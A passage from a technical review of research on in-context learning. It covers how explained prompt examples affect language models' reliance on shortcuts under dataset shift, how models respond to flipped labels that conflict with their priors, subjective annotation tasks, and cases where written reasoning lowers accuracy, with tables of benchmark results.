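Explanations had about as much effect as eight counterexamples, and considerably more for text-davinci-002 when the target was the alternative rule. Both had far less effect than the Bayesian calculation would predict. An ideal learner would need only one counterexample to rule out a shortcut that allows no exceptions, but eight raised GPT-3's use of the standard rule by only 13 points.

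The effect also depended on the feature. When the alternative rule was the genre of the text (government report or fiction), explanations raised text-davinci-002's use of it from 28.7% to 76.4%. When the alternative rule was word overlap, explanations raised text-davinci-002's use of it from 39.2% to 42.3% but lowered GPT-3's from 69.5% to 50.0%. It is unclear why GPT-3 stopped following the overlap rule when the explanations supported it. Possibly it could not check overlap reliably when it had to write out the check.

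Such preferences must come from training, and Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues showed with images how training can change them in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024). They trained transformers from scratch to label birds from examples in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water. Models trained in the usual way did worse on birds whose background was unusual for their kind. Models trained on queries where the background was unrelated to the label did much better when the background was a strong cue.

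### Eight datasets built to defeat shortcuts

Most of the evidence about explanations under shift comes from He and colleagues, who tested five models on eight such datasets. Five of these (HANS, NaN, PICD, ANLI and PAWS) are mentioned above. ISCS has pairs that a simple word-based classifier misclassified with high confidence. ST is a set of stress tests with misspellings, extra negations or nonsense phrases that lengthen the premise. PISP has MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a pattern that usually goes with a different label.

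The eight examples in each prompt came from e-SNLI for most of the inference sets, from ANLI's own training data for ANLI, and from the Quora question pairs (QQP) for PAWS. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The model-written explanations are the ones GPT-3.5-turbo wrote after seeing one sample per label.

| Model | Label-only | Human explanations | Model-written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
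| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.7 |

These averages include two datasets that resemble the examples, SNLI and QQP, and count the three rounds of ANLI separately. Over the eight shifted datasets alone, with ANLI counted once, model-written explanations raised accuracy by 3.5 points for Llama 2 70B, 4.5 for Vicuna, 6.5 for Zephyr, 8.1 for Mistral and 10.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

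The gains vary a lot between datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 75.5% on PISP but only from 72.4% to 76.0% on HANS and from 56.1% to 59.6% on ANLI. On PAWS it rose from 42.9% to 54.0%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Some scores fell, such as Llama 2 70B's on ISCS, which dropped from 63.1% to 57.7%.

Human explanations raised accuracy on SNLI itself for all five models, but for Zephyr, Vicuna and Llama 2 they lowered accuracy on QQP and most of the shifted sets, and so lowered the overall average. Length and copying, covered above, are likely causes. The drops on HANS, from 71.0% to 64.3% for Zephyr and from 69.4% to 62.9% for Vicuna, suggest a more specific one. A model that imitates the pattern "premise, so hypothesis" can write a fluent argument for entailment about any HANS pair, even when the premise does not entail the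 hypothesis. He and colleagues did not test this.

Some of these datasets had been public for years, so they could have been in the models' training data. He and colleagues gave each model the first part of every test item, and the models could reproduce the rest for fewer than 0.001% of items. This rules out word-for-word recall, though a model might still have learned something about a dataset's labels.

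In tests of GPT-3.5-turbo on ANLI, explanations reduced the accuracy lost when the examples came from a different dataset than the test items. With label-only prompts, the model got 62.4% on the first round of ANLI with ANLI examples and 52.6% with e-SNLI examples. With explained prompts, it got 68.5% and 65.0%, so eight explained e-SNLI examples did better than eight label-only ANLI examples. In the second round, using e-SNLI examples lowered accuracy by 7.8 points with label-only prompts and 1.2 points with explained prompts. If the labels mainly conveyed what ANLI pairs look like, the model evidently needed that information less when it reasoned about each pair.

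The explanations themselves may have contributed less than these older models' gains suggest, since simply asking GPT-4o to reason helped it as much as explanations did on ANLI.

### Explained examples or similar examples

Another way to improve a prompt is to retrieve examples that resemble the test input. He et al. compared eight explained examples with three retrieval methods whose examples had labels but no explanations. COSINE compares the meanings of sentences as represented by a small model, BM25 compares their words, and Set-BSR picks a varied set of examples that together cover the content of the test input. The table gives accuracy in percent on SNLI and the seven shifted inference datasets.

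| Prompt | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, shifted | GPT-3.5-turbo, SNLI | GPT-3.5-turbo, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, label-only | 67.1 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
| COSINE | 77.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 58.1 |
| BM25 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
| Set-BSR | 79.9 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Random, explained | 74.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |

Retrieval mostly helped on SNLI and mostly hurt on the shifted sets. Set-BSR gave Zephyr its best SNLI score, nearly 13 points above random examples, but its gain on the shifted data was only 2.5 points, and it lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy there. A likely reason is that the nearest SNLI neighbours of a misleading pair resemble it on the surface and carry the label that the shortcut predicts. If the model then does something close to a vote over the neighbours' labels, as Mishra and colleagues found on some tasks, retrieval strengthens the shortcut.

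The comparison is not quite even, because the retrieved examples had no explanations. Adding them would have meant explaining the whole training set, since the retriever could pick any item in it. It is unknown how retrieved examples with explanations would have done on the shifted sets.

### A reason for every label

Ordinary explained examples give a reason only for the correct label. At test time the model likewise gives reasons for a single label, which it has often chosen before it starts writing them. Honda and Oka tried to prevent this by having the model consider a reason for each label before choosing one.

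They treat the reasons as latent variables, quantities that affect the outcome but do not appear in the data. The first section wrote the probability of a label as a sum over possible reasoning texts r. Honda and Oka replace the single text with a list of L reasons, where L is the number of labels:

r = (r₁, …, r_L)

p(y, r | x) = p(y | r, x) · p(r | x)

Here r₁ is the best case for the first label, r₂ for the second, and so on. An ordinary explained example shows only one element of this list. In their view, this ties the model to the reasons that happened to occur in the examples, which is a weakness when the test data shift. The procedure has four steps:

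1. Take eight labelled examples and one human-written sample explanation per label.
2. For each example and each possible label, correct or not, have a model write a short reason why that label would apply. With three labels, this takes 24 calls instead of eight.
3. Put all the reasons into the example, followed by the correct label, and add an instruction to explore the reasoning for all labels and pick the one with the most valid reasoning.
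4. For a test input, the model writes one reason per label and then its answer.

One of their examples looks like this in shortened form:

```
Premise: A press association has more than 300 student publications, media teams and broadcast programs as members.
Hypothesis to label: The association has over 300 members.
Possible reason for entailment: Its members number more than 300.
Possible reason for neutral: The premise does not give the exact number.
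Possible reason for contradiction: The members are organisations, not individual people.
Answer: entailment
```

One test premise says that David Carter, an American football player born in 1953, played nine seasons in the professional league. The hypothesis is that he played there until he was 52. With ordinary explained examples, GPT-4o noted that the premise does not give the years he played and answered "neutral". Having to write a reason for "contradiction" helped by making it look for evidence against the hypothesis. It worked out that he would have been playing in 2005, which is very unlikely with a nine-season career, and chose "contradiction", the correct label. As its reason for "entailment", it wrote only that the premise could neither confirm nor deny the claim.

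The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over four draws of prompt examples and up to 500 test items per set. SNLI and QQP resemble the prompt examples, and the other sets are shifted.

| Test set | Label-only | Set-BSR | Explained | Reason for every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| QQP | 83.7 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| HANS | 88.1 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
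| NaN | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| PISP | 77.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| ST | 78.3 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 61.1 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| PAWS | 65.2 | 72.3 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Average of the eight shifted sets | 72.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |

Prompts that gave a reason for every label had the best results on seven of the eight shifted test sets, though on HANS they beat label-only prompting by only 0.8 points. On the eighth, PAWS, the retrieval method Set-BSR did slightly better, but it could draw on up to 44,000 labelled examples, while the explained prompts used eight.

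Ordinary explanations lowered accuracy on PAWS for all five models that Honda and Oka tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-4 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1). Each loss was at most 2 points and well within the noise, though the direction was the same for every model. Giving a reason for every label raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points for four of the models and lowered it by nearly 7 for DeepSeek-R1, the smallest. Honda and Oka conclude that this method needs a model that reasons well.

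Writing a reason for each of the three labels might also help just because the model writes more. To test this, GPT-4o wrote three ordinary reasoning texts per input, and a majority vote decided the label. This gave 76.0%, 65.6% and 65.5% on the three ANLI rounds, each a little lower than with a reason for every label. Naming the three possible labels in the instruction of the ordinary explained prompt made little difference. Extra labelled examples did not help much either. With 32 label-only examples instead of eight, GPT-4o scored 70.0%, 60.1% and 63.2%, as one would expect if most of the additional examples fitted the same rules as the first eight.

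On SNLI, the method cost about $0.0043 per test input with GPT-4o at May 2025 rates, compared with $0.0017 for ordinary explained prompting and $0.0009 for label-only prompting.

GPT-4o also made new kinds of errors. One premise is about a 1962 film that Rudolph Maté directed, and the hypothesis is that Maté began directing in 1960. The correct label is "neutral", since the premise does not say when he started. GPT-4o recalled that he had directed films long before 1960 and answered "contradiction". The recalled fact is true, but the task allows only the premise as evidence. In another case, a producer was nominated for the Academy Award for best foreign-language film, and the hypothesis was that he produced films in English. GPT-4o chose "contradiction" although the label was "neutral". Out of 100 test items, Honda and Oka found seven that ordinary explained prompting got right and the new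 method got wrong. Three of the seven involved outside knowledge.

### Why gains can turn into losses on familiar data

Explanations slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on SNLI and QQP. Other models lost more accuracy when given a reason for every label. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.8% to 82.7% on SNLI, and Phi-4 fell from 81.1% to 70.8% on QQP.

Part of the reason is arithmetic, as another invented example shows. Suppose one model follows a shortcut and is right only when the shortcut agrees with the intended rule, while another model reasons and is right 85% of the time on any item. If the shortcut and the intended rule disagree on a share d of the test items, the first model's accuracy is 1 − d. On data like the prompt examples, d might be 0.05, and the shortcut is more accurate, at 95% to 85%. At d = 0.5, reasoning is more accurate, at 85% to 50%. The two are equal at d = 0.15. HANS is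 close to the d = 0.5 case, since counting shared words gives only chance accuracy there. Giving up the shortcut therefore reduces accuracy most on test data where the shortcut usually works.

Honda and Oka suggest that ambiguous labels may also widen the gap between datasets, since SNLI gives each pair one label even when people would disagree about it. On such pairs, a model that reasons carefully may reach a defensible answer that counts as wrong, while a model that has picked up the annotators' habits will match their labels. In addition, a language model wrote the explanations, and its reasons may differ from the annotators'.

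Explained examples may have a third effect on QQP and PAWS, making models more likely to answer "no". In QQP, questions that share many words usually mean the same thing, and PAWS deliberately breaks that link. When a model has to write a reason for "no", it looks for small differences in wording. One example in the prompt, for instance, separates "can't some people" from "don't people" in two questions about thinking for oneself. If the main effect is to make "no" more likely, accuracy should rise on PAWS and fall on QQP, as it did for GPT-4o and Phi-4. Counting the "yes" answers on each set would show how much of the gain on PAWS comes from better reading and how much from a greater tendency to answer "no".

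Explanations can also raise or lower accuracy on familiar and shifted data together. In He and colleagues' experiments, model-written explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on SNLI and all eight shifted sets, while human-written ones lowered the accuracy of three models on QQP and most of the shifted sets. The effect depends on what the explanations lead the model to write and on how well the shortcut works in the test data.

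### Models trained on explanations

In fine-tuning, a model's weights change, and it can learn from thousands of explanations instead of eight. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*, fine-tuned two models, T5-3B and the 11-billion-parameter T0, on part of e-SNLI and ANLI. One version learned to write only the label. The other learned to write the label and then an explanation, as in "No it is neutral because …". Accuracy in percent:

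| Test set | T5-3B, labels | T5-3B, explanations | T0, labels | T0, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.9 | 72.5 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9 | 74.8 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| HANS, shared words | 94.2 | 94.2 | 97.9 | 95.9 |
| HANS, run of words copied from the premise | 46.3 | 30.3 | 20.5 | 37.9 |
| HANS, whole phrase copied from the premise | 38.6 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 53.9 |

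The explanations clearly helped on ANLI, by up to 17 points. The model writes the label before the explanation, so it could not have used that explanation to choose the label, and the gain must come from what it learned in training. The results on HANS are erratic. T0 gained 17 and 30 points on the last two kinds of pair, while T5-3B lost 16 and 22.

Kavumba and colleagues think that explanations weaken the association between single words and labels. They tested this by giving T0 only the hypothesis, which makes the task impossible without shortcuts. The version trained on labels alone still reached 63.7%, while the version trained with explanations scored 33.1%, which is chance. This looks like strong evidence that the second model had not learned the shortcuts, but its training may instead have stopped it from producing sensible labels. Training T0 on random words in place of explanations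 had that effect, cutting its accuracy to 0%, far below chance. Explanations may have had a similar effect here, because an explanation of a pair is nearly useless as a training target when the premise is missing.

Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 smaller models, of 140 to 774 million parameters, on varying amounts of data. On natural language inference, explanations made BART and GPT-2 models less dependent on shortcuts when there were few training pairs, but often more dependent when there were more (up to 100,000). T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every training set size. Within a model family, larger models benefited more from explanations. He and colleagues saw the same with explanations in prompts, where the gain grew from Llama 2 7B to 70B.

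The gains were modest even in the favourable cases. BART-large, trained on 1,000 pairs, had 73.8% accuracy on SNLI items where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.0 points, while shuffled explanations, taken from other pairs, lowered it by 2.5 points. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports more positive results. Models trained with reasons on data full of shortcuts had the best accuracy on clean test sets for all three datasets it covers.

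Ross and colleagues also tried explanations of why the other answers are wrong, which seems close to Honda and Oka's idea. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, with 1,000 training items, explanations of the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%, while explanations of the wrong answers lowered it to 44.2%. Shortening the wrong-answer explanations did not help, so length was not the problem. This is compatible with Honda and Oka's result, because BART-large wrote its explanation after the label and could not use it to choose, whereas GPT-4o compared its reasons before answering.

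## Explanations against what the model already believes

Examples usually carry labels that the model would have given anyway, so a good score does not show that the model learned from them. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), for example, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 90.4% of the film-review sentences in SST-2 correctly with no examples and 92.5% with eight. Only about 6% of its answers with eight examples were both correct and different from those it gave without examples. To test whether examples can change a model's prior judgement, an experimenter needs inputs for which the examples support a different label from the one the model would give on its own.

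The model's answer ŷ can be compared with three labels: the true label y*, the label y₀ that the model gives without examples, and the label ỹ that follows from the rule in the examples.

accuracy = share of inputs where ŷ = y*

agreement with the prior = share of inputs where ŷ = y₀

agreement with the examples = share of inputs where ŷ = ỹ

Suppose the examples label positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that follows its prior calls a plainly positive review "positive", while one that has learned the swap calls it "negative". A model that fully learns the swap therefore has an accuracy near zero when scored against the original labels.

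A model's prior is hard to measure. A prompt without examples also lacks the format that examples supply, so the answer may depend on the wording of the instruction. On the Quora question pairs, Llama 3.1 8B got 40.6% right without examples, which is worse than guessing, and 78.4% with eight. The answers without examples are therefore weak evidence of what the model believes about the task. Some researchers instead shuffle the labels among the examples, as in the tests of task recognition. This measure is also flawed, because mismatched examples can mislead a model, as the tests with swapped explanations showed.

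### Swapped labels without explanations

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets, with one to eight examples and no explanations. In two-label tasks, the examples' labels were swapped. In natural language inference, entailment became neutral, neutral became contradiction, and contradiction became entailment. The table shows results for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over five draws of examples.

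| Dataset | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, eight correct examples | Accuracy, eight swapped examples | Agreement with the swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| SNLI (inference) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of label words, mainly because the "semantic override rate" was zero in every condition. That measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. Since the swap changes every label, no answer can match both, so even a model that had learned the swap perfectly would score zero.

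The other columns are more useful. On sentiment, the model followed the swapped examples about half the time, so the examples clearly changed its answers, but it did not apply a new rule consistently. On inference, it followed them less often than the 33% expected from random guessing. The cycled labels on SNLI made the model less accurate without teaching it the cycle. It got 46.1% of its answers wrong, and only about half of those wrong answers were the label the examples called for.

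Some of the other models followed the swap more often. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training followed it on 62.6% of the SST-2 sentences. Its accuracy fell from 83.4% with two swapped examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped. Gemma 3 4B followed the swap on only 18.4%.

Agreement with the examples can also come from copying. A model that gives the same answer to every input agrees with the swapped examples on half the items of a balanced two-label task. In Liu's tests with eight examples, Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of them had the wrong label and 0% when all eight did. Liu also decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found that, even when all the examples had the wrong label, the middle layers favoured the correct answer nearly every time, but later layers replaced it. So a model can follow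 its examples while some of its layers still compute the label it would have given without them.

Other experiments do not agree on how large a model must be to learn flipped labels. Wei and colleagues saw the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fall from 90.3% to 22.5% when every example's label was flipped, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found, with 16 examples, that larger models give up their priors more easily. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned flipped labels better than chance, but more slowly than arbitrary ones, and did not keep improving with more flipped examples. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it covers, including some with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters, learned tasks with flipped labels.

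### False answers and false explanations

Explanations complicate the conflict, because an explanation can support the prior while the label contradicts it, or the reverse. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both cases on the coin-flip task, questions about dates and GSM8K, using models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They started with four or five examples from earlier research and had GPT-4 write 40 more for each task.

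The false-answer prompts kept the correct explanation but changed the final answer. They swapped "yes" and "no" on the coin task and used a random number or date as the answer on the other two tasks. The false-explanation prompts kept the correct answer and put errors in the explanation, changing "flipped" to "not flipped", moving dates by 30 days, and swapping arithmetic operators, so that plus became minus and times became divided by.

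With four or five examples, neither change made much difference, in line with earlier tests of damaged explanations. The differences grew as Yang and colleagues added examples:

| Task | False answers, up to 40 examples | False explanations, up to 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Steepest fall of the three tasks, with systematic label flipping | Little change |
| Dates | Gradual fall, to nearly half the accuracy | Fall to about half |
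| GSM8K | Gradual fall, to nearly half the accuracy | Fall to about half |

On the coin task, the model followed the labels both when true explanations came with false labels and when false explanations came with true labels. With only two possible answers, a model can learn a simple rule for the last step, such as writing "no" whenever its reasoning ends in "yes". No such rule exists when the false answer is a random number. The false coin explanations may also have been less damaging than they look, because explanations for this task usually count the flips, and the count stays the same if "flipped" always becomes "not flipped".

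On date and arithmetic tasks, where the model has to calculate its answer, the false explanations did as much harm as the false answers. This is probably because the model imitated the false steps, as in the earlier tests with false arithmetic.

### Eight examples or forty

In Yang and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to flip its labels, which they present as a challenge to the claim that small models cannot do this. The result also seems to contradict Krishna Kumar's conclusion, but the two experiments were very different. Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples, no explanations, and labels such as "POS" that have a strong meaning of their own. Yang and colleagues used up to 40 examples, with explanations, on a task where the meaning of "yes" and "no" depends entirely on the question. With similar numbers of examples, the two experiments had similar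 results. Four or five false answers barely affected Yang and colleagues' models, and Krishna Kumar's models still mostly followed the true labels when given four.

The number of examples probably accounts for much of the difference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had Llama 3.1 8B label sentences of financial news with the three sentiment labels permuted. The model learned the new mapping, but it needed many more examples than it had needed to adopt a described personality. They describe the learning with the same kind of odds as in the two-rule illustration of the previous section, except that each further example counts for less:

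log odds of the new rule after N examples = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds of the rule before any examples, which is negative when the rule starts out less likely than not. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. With invented values of 100 to 1 odds against the rule, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the rule is 7% after four examples, 14% after eight, about 50% after 21 and 85% after 40. An experimenter who stopped at eight examples might wrongly conclude that the model cannot learn the rule.

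The explanations may also have helped. Each example in the coin task works out the state of the coin just before the answer, so the model only has to reverse the last word. With a label-only prompt, it has to reverse a judgement that it never writes down. Consistent with this, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that label-only prompting struggled badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a task where the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. That task is much like the coin flip, but the models and prompts differ, so this is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues did not test false answers without explanations. Testing them with 40 coin examples would show how much of the answer reversal depends on the written steps.

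It may also matter whether the examples contradict the meaning of the label or only the model's expectation about the input. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could count the legs of animals in pictures where the count could be unusual. The models got 33.0% right without examples, and 16 examples added 20.7 points. Adding a sentence that stated the usual number (e.g. dogs typically have four legs) lowered accuracy without examples to 28.9%, but examples still added 22.1 points. The number words kept their ordinary meaning in this task, and the examples only had to teach the models to rely on the picture.

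### Emotions and moral judgements

Swapped labels are artificial, but in ordinary work a model's prior also conflicts with the labels when people judge a text differently from the model, as they often do with emotions and morality. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found that priors dominate label-only prompting in emotion recognition, although the priors were inconsistent. Explanations seem like a natural remedy, since they can give the model the annotators' reasons for their labels.

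Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested this with explanations written by people trained in the task. They used two sets of Reddit comments that annotators had labelled, one for seven groups of emotions and the other for six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority. A comment can have several labels or none. The six models ranged from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini. The prompts contained up to 15 examples with explanations or up to 45 with only labels.

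Since answers are sets of labels, they compared two answers A and B by the share of labels in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the model answers "anger, sadness" and the dataset labels the text only "anger", J is 0.5. To measure the prior, they drew the text, label and explanation of each example independently. They then compared the model's answers under a normal explained prompt with its answers under this shuffled prompt and with the dataset's labels.

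On moral concerns, explained prompts did no better than label-only prompts. On emotions, explanations helped the smallest model a great deal but barely helped the best ones. With or without explanations, the larger models' answers were closer to their answers on shuffled prompts than to the dataset's labels. For the smaller models, shuffling the explanations changed the answers more than shuffling the labels did, so these models were at least using the explanations.

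The larger models' reasoning was mostly sensible. When Chochlakis and colleagues read GPT-4o mini's reasoning about moral concerns, they judged 99% of it reasonable and found that the labels followed from it in 87% of cases. The models often missed sarcasm, but in most disagreements they had read the comment sensibly, just differently from the annotators. Each test had only 100 comments. The moral dataset also has few labels per comment, so two sets of answers can look alike because both are mostly empty.

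In a later experiment, reported in *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues included the test text and a label for it among the examples, so the model could answer by copying the label. When the labels were random, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B often failed to copy them on an emotion dataset. Their answers were closer to the dataset's real labels, which they had not been shown, than to the random ones. The smaller models copied more.

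This result can be reconciled with the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, since a prompt in which every label is flipped looks like a rule, while a single odd label among sensible ones looks like an error. When the stronger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, did not copy a label, human raters tended to find that label unreasonable and to prefer the replacement.

### Labels merged from several annotators

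Perhaps the models ignore the examples because the examples follow no consistent rule. Datasets of this kind usually merge the judgements of several annotators by majority vote. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary dataset in which annotators judge texts by their political views. Each text goes to a random set of annotators, so some merged labels reflect Republican views and others Democratic ones. The labels as a whole match nobody's views, and no explanation of them could be both honest and consistent.

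The same six models received the same examples in the same order, and the only difference was whether the labels came from a single annotator or were merged across annotators. With label-only prompts, the models did worse at predicting the merged labels than at predicting most single annotators' labels. On average, the merged labels ranked at the 22nd percentile of predictability among annotators. Annotators who often disagreed with the majority tended to be easier to predict than those who usually agreed. The pattern was weaker with explained prompts, which had fewer runs.

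The evidence is correlational and accounts for only part of the gap. A small classifier trained on the merged labels still beat all the language models by a wide margin. The merged labels must therefore contain patterns that a model can learn from thousands of examples, even if a few dozen in a prompt do not convey them.

### Reasoning without examples on subjective tasks

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, studied the model's own reasoning, without any explained examples. They used Netflix data in which human annotators had answered four yes-or-no questions: whether a user's query is sensitive, whether a generated response is sensitive, whether a text response answers the query well, and whether a recommended title does. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", when the model answered directly and when it wrote its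 reasoning first. The frontier model is an unnamed commercial one.

| Task | Frontier model, direct | Frontier model, reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B, direct | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | Mistral 7B, direct | Mistral 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.707 | 0.724 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.555 | 0.646 |
| Text response quality | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.402 | 0.465 |
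| Title response quality | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.505 | 0.518 |

Reasoning slightly lowered the frontier model's score on three of the four tasks. The differences on response sensitivity and title quality were below 0.01, as was the standard deviation between runs, so they may be noise. The frontier model lost more on response sensitivity with a majority vote over eight answers, falling from 0.690 to 0.574. A second commercial model, built for reasoning, scored below the frontier model's direct answers on all four tasks. Mistral gained on all four tasks and Qwen on two. As in the emotion experiments, the weaker model gained more.

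Dong and colleagues suspect that models trained on mathematics use the wrong style of reasoning for such questions. They also asked the frontier model to reason as each of 1,500 invented people, and its scores on one sensitivity task ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. The extremes of 1,500 attempts are partly luck, but such a wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on whose standpoint the model takes, which the instructions didn't specify.

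### What an explanation can convey about a judgement

An explanation can move a model off its prior if it states a rule that the model can apply to the next input. For example, one annotator of the moral dataset tended to mark a comment as about authority whenever it mentioned an authority figure, while the others did not. Chochlakis and colleagues wrote this habit into the explanations and measured F1 on the authority label, with shuffled examples as the prior.

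| Model | Label-only, shuffled | Label-only, annotator's labels | Explained, shuffled | Explained, annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

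Explained prompts raised the average by about 0.13 with only 15 examples, while label-only prompts raised it by 0.09 with 45. GPT-4o mini was the only model that did not gain from the explained version. The scores are still low, and the standard deviations are often 0.05 or more. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the rule, because the annotator used the authority label often and a model could score higher just by writing it more often. The F1 for equality, a label for which the researchers saw no clear pattern, also rose for five of the six models with explained prompts, by 0.06 on average.

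Most judgements of this kind are not based on such a rule. One example in the moral dataset is a comment that calls a politician's rebuke of the EU interesting, labelled "none". The explanation is that the commenter is interested but expresses no moral sentiment, which restates the label without specifying how much sentiment would have been enough.

In the hate speech dataset HateXplain, three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the posts on which annotators disagreed only about whether they were hateful or merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58.2% marked sets of words with an overlap J above 0.5, and some marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed about the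 label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed.

The marked words are a kind of explanation, but they fit either label equally well. The annotators saw the same evidence and put the boundary between labels in different places. Such an explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two rules, so it gives a model no reason to move from its prior. To shift the model, an explanation would have to state where the boundary is, which annotators may be unable to put into words.

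The model also cannot be relied on to find the rule from the labels. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) reports that when models wrote rules from labelled examples, flipping all the labels changed the rules' accuracy by less than 3% in most cases. The models based their rules on what they already believed about the task.

Labels alone can still convey an unstated standard if there are enough of them. In a 2025 competition, systems had to identify the emotion that most people would think a speaker feels. In *Team Unibuc*, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025) raised the macro-F1 of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.69 to 0.77 by increasing the number of label-only examples from six to 600. With a prompt that made it explore several lines of reasoning, Gemini scored 0.63 with six examples and 0.64 with 20. Marchitan and colleagues read the reasoning in cases where a model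 disagreed with the annotators and thought the model was right most of the time.

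## How written reasoning can lower accuracy

Explained prompting usually makes a model write before it answers, and this writing can lower accuracy overall. InstructGPT, for example, lost 15 points on e-SNLI. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from prompts whose examples carry no explanations. With those prompts, an experimenter can include or omit a request for reasoning and change almost nothing else.

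### Nine tasks with a hidden rule

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models tasks in which one definite rule turns every input into its output ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The prompt shows between two and 14 solved cases, and the model has to produce the output for a new input. In List Function, for instance, the rule might be to keep whatever follows the first zero, so that 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 becomes 53, 73. The models answered 8,594 such items, once directly and once after a request to reason first. Average accuracy, in percent:

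| Dataset | What the model has to do | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | The same with small grids | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | The same with a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| RAVEN | Supply the missing symbol in a row | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into sequences of actions | 62.8 | 60.0 |
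| MiniSCAN | Translate invented words by invented rules | 20.9 | 17.2 |
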